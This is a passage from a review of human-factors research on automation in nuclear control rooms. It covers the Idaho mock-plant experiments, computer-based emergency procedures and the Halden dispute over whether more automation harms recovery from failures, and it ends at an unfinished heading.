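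Jamieson and Skraaning objected to applying the meta-analysis's results to complex work. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, and in one of the other four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, tested a return to manual work, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the trade-off might predict performance in simple work, but saw little evidence that it does so in complex work. The meta-analysis had found no sign that expertise changed the effect, but with so few expert participants it could hardly have detected such a change.

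### A mock chemical plant in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested the trade-off with new reactors in mind. There were few realistic simulators because most advanced reactors existed only as early designs, so the laboratory's researchers built a simpler process that a psychology student could learn quickly. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes this process in detail.

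The operator works for an imaginary company that mixes a fictional chemical with hot water for two customers. Water enters a heater tank, where it must stay between 110 and 130°F (43 and 54°C). It then flows through a storage tank into two mixing tanks, one for each customer, where pumps add the chemical. The operator has to keep seven values in range: the levels in the four tanks, one temperature and two concentrations. These values interact, so adding water to the heater tank, for example, raises the level but cools the water already in it. The two products stand for the electricity and heat supplied by a small reactor, and changes in the customers' orders stand for changes in demand for power.

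People ran this plant in four conditions:

- **Manual:** the operator worked every pump, valve and heater, with only trend lines and visual alarms for help.
- **Intermediate:** when a value began to drift, a message proposed a remedy and estimated how much time was left. If the operator confirmed, the software carried out the remedy.
- **Adaptable:** the operator could hand any of four parts of the process to the automation and take them back. A part could run automatically only if the parts upstream of it did too.
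- **Automatic:** the software ran everything while the operator watched, ready to switch any pump or valve to manual.

The researchers were most interested in the adaptable automation condition, in which the operator decides during the work what to delegate. In adaptive automation, the software shifts work to or from the operator when a trigger occurs, such as a high workload. Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, discuss flexible allocation as a response to the human costs of high automation. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, report that two ways of triggering a shift had consistently improved performance in laboratory studies: delegation by the operator, and measurement of the operator's engagement from the brain's electrical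 activity. They considered the brain measurement too intrusive for a control room.

Letting operators choose what to delegate was meant to keep them engaged with the plant while giving them most of the benefit of full automation. An NRC research letter likewise found limited evidence that adaptive automation helps operators recognise a failure and recover from it. But most earlier studies had compared flexible automation with fully manual or fully automatic work, and few had compared it with the obvious alternative, a fixed intermediate level.

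### Two experiments with different volunteers

In the first Idaho experiment (2014), 101 psychology students each spent about an hour on the plant. Each student worked in one of the four conditions and did two runs, one without a fault and one in which a pump failed to start automatically. The researchers found no difference between intermediate and adaptable automation.

This result is hard to interpret. The plant needed constant adjustment, and many students lost control of it and never regained it. Students also handed over about as many actions in the intermediate condition as in the adaptable one, so the two conditions may have differed little in practice. Le Blanc and colleagues suggested that students with so little training might never have reached an acceptable level of awareness.

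The second experiment, in 2015, had far fewer participants but gave them much more practice. Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, spent ten hours each on an improved version of the plant. They first had to run it by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown. In each of four later sessions, they completed one 20-minute run in every condition. Each run contained two changes in a customer's order and two pump faults. In some faults the pump's automation failed, and in others the flow began to fall without an explicit warning. If a value went much too high or too low, the simulation recorded a safety shutdown and reset.

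The table gives the average number of seconds, out of each minute, during which at least one value was out of range.

| Condition | Minute before an order change | Minute of the change | Minute after the change | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

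Each step towards full automation improved performance in normal operation but worsened it after a fault. Safety shutdowns followed a similar but less regular pattern. The 508 trials with an order change had 17 shutdowns: nine in the manual condition, three in the intermediate, four in the adaptable and one in the automatic. Shutdowns were more common after faults, averaging 0.06 per fault in the manual and intermediate conditions, 0.11 in the adaptable and 0.13 in the automatic.

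The shutdowns after faults are weak evidence because one participant had 23 of them in 29 trials. That is nearly half of the group's total, which was roughly 50 based on an overall rate of about 0.1 per fault and about 32 faults per person. The times out of range depend less on a single person, although participants' averages after a fault still ranged from 2 to 35 seconds. Le Blanc and colleagues gave no significance tests for any of these differences.

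The comparison also slightly favoured manual work, because operators in the automatic condition had to switch a pump to manual before adjusting its flow, a step unnecessary for those who already had it in manual. Switching takes one mouse click and a menu choice, so it probably explains only a small part of the 11-second gap between the conditions.

The evidence on situation awareness is much weaker than the evidence on performance. The screen froze three times in each run while the participant answered questions about the plant. The average score for questions about events in the last three minutes was 5.81 out of 6 in the manual condition and 5.73 in the automatic condition. When asked which values were currently out of range, participants scored lowest in the manual condition, at 6.83 out of 7, compared with about 6.94 in the other three conditions. Le Blanc and colleagues pointed out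 that this question is easier when nothing is out of range, as was usual with more automation. They nevertheless concluded that awareness was poorer with more automation, with one exception. Nearly everyone scored close to full marks, so the questions could not have revealed much of a difference, and the results don't establish that lost awareness caused the slower recovery.

### Why delegation did not escape the trade-off

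Le Blanc and colleagues predicted that adaptable automation would beat the intermediate condition both in normal operation and after faults. It did better around order changes but worse after faults, so they concluded that it had fulfilled only half its promise. Participants liked it, rating it the most stable and least complex of the four conditions and the one that left them the most spare mental capacity.

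The results are slightly more favorable to adaptable automation than that verdict suggests. In the minute after an order change, it achieved about 83% of the improvement that full automation brought over manual work. After a fault, it incurred about 56% of full automation's penalty. The trade-off remains, but it is better than losing one second of fault performance for every second gained elsewhere.

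One likely explanation for the penalty is that people delegated most of the plant and then had little to do but watch, as in the automatic condition. This is a guess, because Le Blanc and colleagues did not report how much people delegated in the second experiment. In the intermediate condition, operators had to make a decision whenever a value drifted, which would have kept drawing their attention back to individual tanks. If this explanation is right, making frequent decisions about the plant helped operators in a way that a single decision to delegate did not.

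This fits the meta-analysis's advice to keep people choosing actions. It fits less well with Endsley and Kaber's (1999) *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the experiment from which Idaho took its intermediate level. They found that people recovered poorly from failures if the automation had been carrying out the actions. In Idaho's intermediate condition, the software carried out every remedy the operator confirmed, yet people recovered almost as well as in the manual condition. Endsley and Kaber also found higher situation awareness when the automation selected among the options, the step the meta-analysis identified as dangerous. The two experiments used different tasks, and they do not establish which part of the work an operator most needs to keep.

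The net benefit of automation depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is. Compared with manual work, full automation reduced time out of range by 19 seconds over the three minutes around an order change, but increased it by 11 seconds after a fault. Order changes and faults were equally common in the experiment, so automation was better overall unless a second out of range after a fault was more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a second around an order change. If faults were a hundred times rarer, it would have to be more than about 170 times as harmful for manual work to be better. In a reactor it might well be, since ordinary drift may reduce output slightly while a mishandled failure can damage the fuel.

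Oxstrand and colleagues acknowledged that the Idaho results contradict three earlier studies, including one on supervising several uncrewed vehicles. They thought the simplified plant and the participants' lack of nuclear experience might explain the contradiction, and called for experiments with experienced operators in a realistic setting.

### Automatic and semi-automatic modes in nuclear work

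Some research on nuclear tasks has compared automatic modes with semi-automatic ones, in which the operator starts or approves each step. *Levels of Automation and User Control* is based partly on interviews in Sweden (2008) with seven turbine operators from the Oskarshamn 3 plant, who were at a simulator for their annual training. When they ran the turbine by hand, they felt more in control, but they were slower and less accurate and found it hard to monitor the whole plant at the same time. With more automation, they had trouble following the automatic sequences and lost their place in the procedures. They often preferred a mode that advanced one step at a time, because it was fast and accurate and still let them feel in control.

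The operators also found it hard to see on the display which conditions governed the automatic sequences. Some of their difficulty with full automation may therefore have come from the display, which a designer could fix without reducing the automation. Interviews with seven people about a mode they like can't show how well they would cope if it failed.

A simulation experiment published in 2009 compared an automatic and a semi-automatic mode for controlling nuclear plant processes. The automatic mode significantly reduced mental demand, but participants found it frustrating. Situation awareness was similar in both modes. Participants were evenly split over which mode they preferred for generating and selecting actions. The researchers recommended involving operators in both functions, even in the automatic mode.

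In another experiment, students acting as reactor operators answered the automation's requests for input faster at higher levels of automation. But they also reported a higher mental workload on tasks that involved checking the plant or responding to it, possibly because supervising the software was itself demanding.

### What novices can show

The case for using students is mostly practical. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) note in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* that researchers struggle to get access to trained operators, and that small samples make it hard to draw substantial conclusions. With volunteers, an experimenter can also repeat the same fault many times and compare conditions that differ almost only in the automation. A result like Idaho's is therefore reasonable evidence that automation can slow people's response to a fault. If the cause is a general limit on attention,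 trained operators probably have the same limit.

Such experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in a control room, and they may overstate or understate it. The Idaho volunteers met a fault about every ten minutes. Operators who rarely see their equipment fail might be slower to suspect it. But licensed operators know their plant far better and have procedures and colleagues to help them, whereas the volunteers worked alone and were still learning. The volunteers' time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds in the first session to 8.1 in the fourth, a change more than half as large as the gap between manual and automatic control. The researchers also measured only the first minute after each fault, so their results are weak evidence about a slow disturbance that takes a crew half an hour to diagnose.

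Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, analysed how students and professional operators differed on the Rancor Microworld, a simplified reactor simulator. In an early comparison on Rancor, operators did better than students and called the simulator representative, but there were too few operators for firm conclusions. Even a large difference in skill would not show whether automation affects the two groups differently. To test that, researchers would have to vary the level of automation for both groups and see whether the same trade-off appears.

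Idaho researchers have since developed a testbed that could be used for this, described in *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025). It combines Rancor with an on-screen procedure system and HUNTER, a program that imitates a reactor operator. HUNTER acts as the automation, and researchers can change which activities it performs to create distinct levels of automation on the same simulated plant. The purpose is to find out which levels work best in advanced reactors, where the pressure for more automation is largely economic.

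*Rancor Integrated Procedure System (RIPS)* describes a procedure system that records how the operator uses each procedure, together with data from the simulated plant. Researchers should be able to use these records to measure errors and the time each step takes, and to see where in a task the operator falls behind the automation. The system also works with full-scope training simulators, so researchers could try an experiment on students first and then repeat it with licensed crews.

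## Computer-based emergency procedures

An emergency procedure is a set of written steps for bringing a plant to a safe state after something has gone wrong. The steps cover monitoring, decisions and control, which *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) gives as the purposes of plant procedures in general. Software that automates a procedure can therefore take over almost any part of an operator's work in an accident, from reading a gauge to stopping a pump, and it can do so a little at a time.

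### One step on paper

Many American emergency procedures have two columns. The left column gives a check and the result the crew should find. The right column, headed "Response Not Obtained", gives the action to take if the crew does not find it. For example, a crew may have to decide whether to cut back the emergency injection pumps, the decision that went wrong at Three Mile Island. In a simplified version of this step, the left column reads "Check reactor pressure: stable or rising", and the right column reads "Leave injection pumps running and go to step 20". If the pressure is stable or rising, the crew continues to the next step and stops a pump.

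With a paper procedure, an operator checking pressure finds the gauges, usually several, makes sure they agree, and watches them long enough to see a trend before reporting to the supervisor. The supervisor then chooses the branch of the procedure to follow and marks the place on the page. The crew also has to remember instructions that stay in force after they have moved past them, such as one to restart the pumps if the pressure falls again.

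*Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks* distinguishes errors of skipping a step, selecting the wrong object and performing the wrong operation, such as pressing "open" instead of "close". In the example, the operator might read a steam pressure gauge by mistake, or the supervisor might turn to the wrong page. *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1995 NRC report in which problems with following paper procedures contributed to most reportable events. Crews had trouble finding the right procedure, working through several nested procedures, and dividing their attention. These problems are the main safety argument for putting procedures on a computer, although a computer would not necessarily have prevented those events.

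### The same step on a screen

IEEE Standard 1786, a guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sorts computer-based procedures into three types. *Levels of Digitization, Digitalization, and Automation for Advanced Reactors* (Boring, Ulrich and Lew, 2023) describes what each type can do under the standard's 2022 edition.

A Type 1 procedure shows the text on a screen and may have links between steps or procedures. The operator still reads the gauges, judges the trend and works the controls. It saves the crew only the search through binders, and a wrong click can still take them to the wrong step.

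A Type 2 procedure also shows plant data inside the step and evaluates the step's logic. In the example, the screen shows the current pressure and marks the check "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The procedure may also link to controls on a separate system. The operator still has to judge whether the result is right, accept a branch and stop the pump, but no longer has to find the gauges, compare them and watch the trend.

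Skipping those tasks allows new errors. A programmer has to turn "stable" into a rule, for example that pressure has fallen by no more than 2 bar in five minutes. A leak that lowers the pressure by 0.3 bar a minute would pass that test, despite lowering it by 18 bar in an hour. Wrong sensor input is more dangerous. A frozen sensor gives a steady reading, so the software would mark the check "satisfied" while the real pressure fell. A crew that accepted the result would stop a pump it needed. Designers can program the software to compare several sensors and flag disagreements, but this fails if the sensors share a fault.

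An operator may also accept a branch without reading it, especially after dozens of correct results. With a Type 2 procedure, the crew can complete the step without anyone checking the pressure, whereas a paper procedure requires someone to read a gauge and report the value.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* describes a measure of procedural task complexity that combines the amount of information, the number of actions, the logic connecting the steps, the plant knowledge required, and the difficulty of establishing criteria for a judgement. Type 2 software handles much of the information and logic, but operators need as much plant knowledge as before to notice a wrong result.

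A Type 3 procedure adds controls to the page and may carry out a sequence of steps on the operator's command. The most automated form would evaluate the pressure, take the branch and stop the pump. The operator starts the sequence, watches it and intervenes if necessary, but could skip reading the individual steps. A frozen sensor can then cause the pump to stop without anyone touching the pump's control. Putting the control on the page makes operators less likely to select the wrong one, but if the designer linked the wrong control, every crew that uses the procedure will make the same mistake.

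Boring and colleagues warn against treating the three types as levels of automation. They read the standard as making the ability to run a sequence optional for Type 3, so one Type 3 system may only put a pump's stop button next to the text while another carries out ten steps at a time. They suggest a separate Type 4 for automation, which would be useful because this difference matters a great deal for oversight. But they also class the required features of Type 2 as largely a digital version of what was there before, which seems wrong for software that evaluates steps. Such software automates analysis in the four-stage model, and Hall and colleagues, a group that includes all three of these researchers, call it information automation.

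If the display fails, the crew can lose its place in any of the three types of procedure. With Type 1, the crew must remember which step it had reached and which earlier instructions still apply. With Type 2, it may also have no recent gauge readings of its own. With an automated Type 3 procedure, it must find out which pumps and valves the software had already operated. The operators at Fukushima faced a similar problem with the isolation condenser.

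### Better performance with less awareness

*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared three formats of emergency operating procedures in a simulated steam generator tube rupture. The participants were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, aged 20 to 27, who had never operated a plant's control system. Each worked alone at four screens and followed procedures from a real plant. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each participant handled the accident once with each format, in random order.

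The paper format was separate from the computer. The electronic format showed images of the paper pages on a screen, with links between procedures and to the control displays. The computer-based format also brought up the readings and equipment needed for each step. As described, this format did not evaluate or carry out steps, so it had only some Type 2 features.

The experimenters froze each run once, at a random moment, and asked participants about the three levels of situation awareness. After the run, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Qing and colleagues also scored each run for operational performance, but did not explain how they calculated the score.

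Students performed best with the computer-based format, scoring 21.9 points higher than with paper and 15.3 higher than with the electronic format. Their workload was lowest with the computer-based format and highest with paper, but of its six components, only physical demand differed significantly between formats. The experiment is therefore better evidence that computers reduced the students' physical effort than that they reduced mental effort.

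The computer-based format lowered situation awareness compared with paper. Scores were about 19 percentage points lower for perceiving the plant's state and about 18 points lower for predicting what would happen next, but comprehension did not differ significantly. The electronic format scored between the other two, and its overall awareness score was not significantly below that of paper. Qing and colleagues thought the students who used the computer-based format had mostly watched the procedure screen and neglected the other three screens. They suggested that comprehension did not differ because all the students had learned about the plant beforehand.

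Qing and colleagues concluded that reduced awareness can severely affect operators' decisions in an accident. This is plausible, but the experiment did not show it, because the students performed best with the format that left them least aware. The procedure suited the accident and the computer showed the right data, so ignoring the other screens had little effect on a student's performance. A better test would have shown a second fault on one of those screens, or fed a wrong reading into the procedure. Qing and colleagues also noted that they had studied only single operators, whereas a crew normally handles a real accident.

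### The comparison on Rancor

Hall and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on all three IEEE types, using the simplified Rancor reactor simulator. Most of the 27 participants were interns at Idaho National Laboratory, and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. Each person used only one type. After a training video and three minutes of practice on each task, they started up the reactor in three trials and, in three others, diagnosed a loss of feedwater and shut the reactor down.

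| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned during start-up | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
| Actions taken after loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| Workload rating, both tasks | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Self-rated situation awareness, both tasks | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |

People using Type 2 procedures earned significantly more during start-up than people using Type 1, and they tripped the reactor least often. Type 1 led to more unfinished runs and a higher workload than the other two types. Situation awareness did not differ significantly overall, but in the start-up runs alone, people using Type 2 rated their awareness higher than people using Type 3. Hall and colleagues suggested that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot" because it provides data and step logic but leaves the controls outside the procedure.

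The evidence for a sweet spot is weak. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the analysis counted every run as a separate observation, so ten people supplied 30 start-up runs for Type 1. Runs by the same person tend to be alike, so counting them separately makes the results look more certain than they are. Two or three unusually capable people in the Type 2 group could have produced its advantage. Hall and colleagues called their findings preliminary.

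The two experiments also gave different results on when awareness suffers. In Qing's, it fell when the computer put plant data into the procedure. On Rancor, people with Type 2, which adds plant data to the text, rated their awareness higher on average than people with Type 1, and people with Type 3, which has the plant data and adds controls, rated theirs lowest. The measures may explain why plant data seemed to lower awareness in only one experiment. Qing and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers, while Hall and colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding and attention, and someone who has missed a change on another screen does not know to give a lower rating. The plant in Rancor is also much simpler to keep track of. Qing's result is probably the better guide to a real control room on this point, although both experiments used novices.

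### Asking for consent

The simplest way to keep an operator involved is to require consent before each action. The NRC's guidelines distinguish operation by consent, in which automation acts when the operator directs it to, from operation by exception, in which it acts unless the operator intervenes. Requiring consent is meant to make operators think about an action before they approve it.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) reports an NRC experiment that compared management by consent with management by exception. Forty-five students worked through a 25-step procedure for a loss of alternating current on a modified pressurised water reactor simulator. The software evaluated every step and got two wrong. Under consent, the student had to approve or override each result. Under exception, the procedure advanced automatically unless the student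 overrode the result within a set time.

Students responded in 7.3 seconds on average under exception and 8.8 under consent, a difference that seems small for most emergencies. But they felt more time pressure under exception, rating it 28 out of 100 compared with 19, perhaps because they had to keep track of the time left for an override. Their trust in the software did not differ significantly. Watkins and colleagues measured performance only by response time, so the experiment does not establish whether consent helped students catch the two wrong results.

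*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article that reports the same experiment and compares it with an earlier one that had no automation. Average workload was 22 out of 100 under consent and 31 without automation. The tasks and conditions were similar but not identical, so automation may not account for the whole difference.

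A second NRC experiment did measure accuracy, but only under consent. Its 31 students worked through 45 steps, and the software was wrong on six. On the 17 steps that involved checking an instrument or control, students gave the right answer about 94% of the time. A student who accepted every result would have scored 88% on these steps, because the software was wrong on only two of them. A score of 94% means about 16 right answers, and at most 15 can have come from accepting correct results, so on average students rejected at least one of the two wrong results. They may have rejected nearly all of the wrong results or only about half.

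Watkins and colleagues also report how much students depended on the automation, but for these checks their formula counts rejecting a wrong result as dependence, so it cannot show how much they depended on it. The students noticed only 58% of the changes on a set of gauges they were supposed to watch as a side task, even though they rated their workload as very low. When a step called for an action, the software performed it after ten seconds if the student had not, so it did not always need the student's consent.

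How students use computer-based emergency procedures is a poor guide to how licensed operators would use them. Licensed crews have tried partly and fully automated procedures in experiments at Halden, Norway, but researchers disagree about the results.

### Hold points, raw values and a second check

A hold point is a step at which an automatic sequence stops until an operator confirms that it should continue. If a crew has to confirm every action, they may soon do so without reading. With only three or four hold points in a procedure, a designer can put them where a mistake would do the most damage. In the example, the software could carry out the preceding checks itself, then wait for the crew to confirm that the pressure is holding before it shuts off an injection pump. This compromise seems sensible, but the number and position of hold points rest on expert judgement, and none of the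 student experiments varied them.

Showing the raw values behind a result makes it easier to check. Next to the word "satisfied", the screen could show the rule for a stable pressure and a trend line from each sensor. If one sensor has frozen, its line will be flat while the others fall. The evidence for this design is indirect. On Rancor, Type 2 procedures showed both data and step logic and did well, but Hall and colleagues compared them with plain text, not with a display that gave only the result. In another laboratory study, people became more likely to detect unexpected failures when procedure information was built into the displays of the plant's systems, so that they did not have to switch between the two. That result is also relevant to Qing's finding about neglected screens. But neither study tested whether raw values help people catch a wrong evaluation, and operators who accept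 results without reading them will not read the values either.

A second crew member can check the result, as crews already do with paper procedures, but the check is of little use unless it is independent. If two people each miss half of all wrong results and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss a quarter. If the second person just reads the same result from the same screen, the pair may miss nearly half. The second person should therefore read the pressure from an instrument that does not depend on the procedure software, preferably before seeing the software's answer. This advice follows from how crews work and from evidence that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The experiments with computer-based procedures described above did not test it.

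### Going back to paper

Plants can keep paper copies in case the procedure display fails. To use them, the crew needs the number of the current step, a list of earlier instructions still in force and, if the software was running a sequence, a record of what it had done. One solution is for the supervisor to mark a paper copy at each major branch. This takes some effort during an emergency, but it also makes the supervisor think about where the procedure is going. However, paper does not replace lost instruments, as the crew at Fukushima found.

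The case for paper backup again rests mainly on expert judgement. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler based their guidance for NRC reviewers on a survey of research on computer-based procedures and related areas. *Review of the IEEE Standard for Computerized Operating Procedure Systems*, written while the standard was in development, noted that the NRC's guidance was out of date on some functions and human performance issues. The student experiments did not include a failure of the procedure display. Researchers could test the effect of such a failure on a training simulator by blanking the display partway through an accident, timing how long a crew takes to resume at the right step, and recording which earlier instructions it forgets.

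## The Halden experiments on automated procedures and the dispute over them

The students and interns in the procedure experiments were still learning their simulated plants. Licensed crews have tried automated procedures at Halden, Norway, where the Institute for Energy Technology runs an international research programme under the OECD. The programme, long known as the Halden Reactor Project, has a control-room laboratory with full-scope simulators, including NORS, which simulates a pressurised water reactor, and HAMBO, which simulates a boiling water reactor. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

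Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Norwegian institute reanalysed data from four of the programme's automation studies. In their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they concluded that there was less basis than they had anticipated for predicting operators' performance from the level of automation, and that such predictions could lead designers to build unsafe systems. This put them at odds with the researchers behind the routine-failure trade-off, and the two sides were still arguing in 2024.

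### Three of the four studies

The researchers in the 1998 study wanted to compare high and low automation in realistic work. They assumed that the amount of automation in a real plant depends on the task, so varying it independently of the task would create situations no operator would ever meet. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer therefore wrote six realistic scenarios for NORS and classified each by its level of automation. The drawback was that differences between the scenarios could also explain any difference in results between high and low automation.

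Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the experts' classification against technical data. For each scenario, they recorded how many automatic devices took part and for how long. The devices included controllers, protection systems, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. They also counted how often operators did a device's work by hand. They first calculated an index by subtracting manual interventions from automatic actions, then used durations in place of counts, and then calculated a separate index for each kind of device. None of the indexes matched the experts' classification, and by choosing among them, Jamieson and Skraaning could have given a scenario almost any level of automation.

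They asked whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality, but the result does not justify so broad a doubt. An index based on how many devices are active in an hour gives the same weight to a controller making a small adjustment and a protection system tripping the reactor. The four-stage model instead describes how much of a particular function a machine performs. Researchers in the later Halden experiments ranked several versions of a single procedure system without this problem. The 1998 study is a good reason not to assign one level of automation to a whole scenario or plant.

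One of the two procedure experiments of 2002 took place in France, on the FITNESS simulator at the electricity company EDF. People worked faster in normal conditions with more automated procedures, but automation had no significant effect on their performance after a failure, their situation awareness or their workload. The experiment therefore found the benefit that the trade-off predicts but not the harm. Judging by the statistics, only about six people took part, under three conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the experiment could easily have missed a harmful effect.

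The 2009 study on HAMBO involved much more automation. The software took the plant from a cold start to 50% power and monitored it for ordinary deviations. Operators new to this kind of automation helped the software when equipment failed. The researchers expected operators to fall out of the loop. To find cases, they looked for unusually low scores on situation awareness and task performance, and reviewed videos, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also watched each run and pressed buttons to mark when a crew seemed to lose track of the plant's state and when the crew recovered.

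This search produced 17 probable events. After experts reviewed each one, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The search was thorough, but the study had no less automated condition with which to compare the same crews' performance. It varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, and kept automation high throughout. A search for unusually bad moments also can't detect a loss that affects every crew about equally.

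### The published test

The remaining experiment from 2002 is the strongest of the four, and most of the dispute concerns it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used it to test the trade-off with licensed crews. Eight three-operator crews each completed four scenarios on HAMBO, one at each degree of automation. They carried out the procedure by hand in one condition and used increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system in the other three.

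Each scenario began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, small valves that operate larger ones, and checked that every relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. As at Three Mile Island, the right response was to shut a block valve.

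A disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, then brought the relief system into use. Finally, the reactor tripped, the relief valves opened again, and the same one stuck. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the reactor from cooling too fast and losing water. Each of the four scenarios had a different disturbance and a different failed relief valve.

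The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the task, or how much workload they reported. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The researchers measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire, in which operators rated after each scenario how important each of eight plant measurements had been. The researchers then scored whether these ratings agreed with those of experts.

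As automation increased, operators reported worse cooperation with it and more difficulties from being out of the loop. These effects were larger than the one on situation awareness. The degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings, after allowing for differences between people. Jamieson and Skraaning give 30% for situation awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four degrees of automation. On the overall test used for the ratings, the published statistics imply about 11% for situation awareness, and the result is only just significant (p = 0.05).

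### Whether the automation failed

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis that supports the trade-off. They welcomed the use of licensed operators, which their own evidence lacked, but said the experiment did not test their prediction.

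Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the failure at Halden was in a plant valve, while the procedure system worked correctly. The trade-off concerns what happens when an aid becomes unavailable or makes errors, for example by suggesting a wrong step or by not telling the operator about a critical state of the relief system. Wickens and colleagues thought a more automated aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, in which case the absence of a penalty would be no surprise.

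Jamieson and Skraaning answer that automation depends on the equipment around it, and that operators often lose its help because something else has broken. The stuck valve stopped the procedure system from continuing, so the crew lost the system's support just as they would have if the software had crashed. Endsley sides with Wickens on most of the dispute, but she agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point and considered the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures.

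That answer shows that the experiment is relevant, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered. When a procedure system stops, its failure is fairly obvious. A frozen sensor is more dangerous because the software keeps running with no sign of a fault. No crew in this experiment had to catch a wrong result, so the experiment is evidence about taking over from an aid that has halted and has no bearing on commission errors.

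Jamieson and Skraaning's labels for the result have also changed. In their 2018 comparison with the experiments in the meta-analysis, they entered it under routine performance and left failure performance blank. In the 2020 paper, they described the same experiment as measuring failure performance, with no measure of routine performance. The scenario, a broken valve during a routine test with working software, probably fits neither label well.

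Another of the five objections concerned the missing measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues argued that nobody can fully evaluate a trade-off by measuring only one side. Jamieson and Skraaning can reply that the predicted loss is a separate claim, and that they tested it. But without a routine measure, nobody knows whether the more automated versions helped the crews at all. If they did not, the crews may have relied on them very little, in which case their performance would have suffered little when the automation stopped. The French experiment measured both routine and failure performance, but with far fewer people.

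### What the operators knew and what they said

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire measured whether operators knew which information was important, but a crew needs to know the actual state of the plant to respond to a failure. They further suggested that the scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. This is less convincing, because the same operators answered at all four degrees of automation and presumably knew the plant about equally well each time.

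Endsley added that the questionnaire came at the end, when operators may already have worked out what was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve came up repeatedly throughout the scenario, so operators had it in mind all along and did not have to reconstruct an isolated event. Even so, a crew that understood the fault after two minutes could get the same score as one that needed twenty.

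Endsley called the questionnaire unvalidated and complained that its only supporting documents were internal and unavailable. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough for process control. They had developed theirs as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking method, whose scores had correlated with an established measure in two earlier studies. That correlation gives some support to the eye-tracking method, but much less to the questionnaire. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) posted the experiment's scales and instruments online, so other researchers can try them.

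They also accused their critics of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of lost awareness. The accusation seems fair, but it weakens the meta-analysis's result on awareness without strengthening their own.

Endsley also argued that higher awareness, even if real, would not contradict the trade-off. Automation can free people's attention for the plant as long as no other task competes for it, and in Endsley's view the Halden operators had only a checklist to work through. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected this description, saying that their crews were watching for deviations and diagnosing several problems at once, as crews do in any realistic scenario. They are better placed than Endsley to know what the crews were doing, and the competing work makes their result more interesting.

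The operators' own ratings fit the trade-off better than the rest of the data, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given them too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the trade-off does not predict how operators feel about automation. The operators might have disliked the system because it was new to them, or might have told the experimenters what they seemed to want to hear. The psychologist Shayne Loft took the ratings more seriously, arguing that experts sense how close they are to the limit of what they can handle, and can keep their performance steady by working differently until some extra demand is too much for them. If that happened here, the ratings were an early warning of strain that did not show in the performance scores. The data can't show whether this or simple unfamiliarity explains the ratings, but an experimenter could find out by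 letting crews use the system for several weeks and then asking them again.

### What eight crews can show

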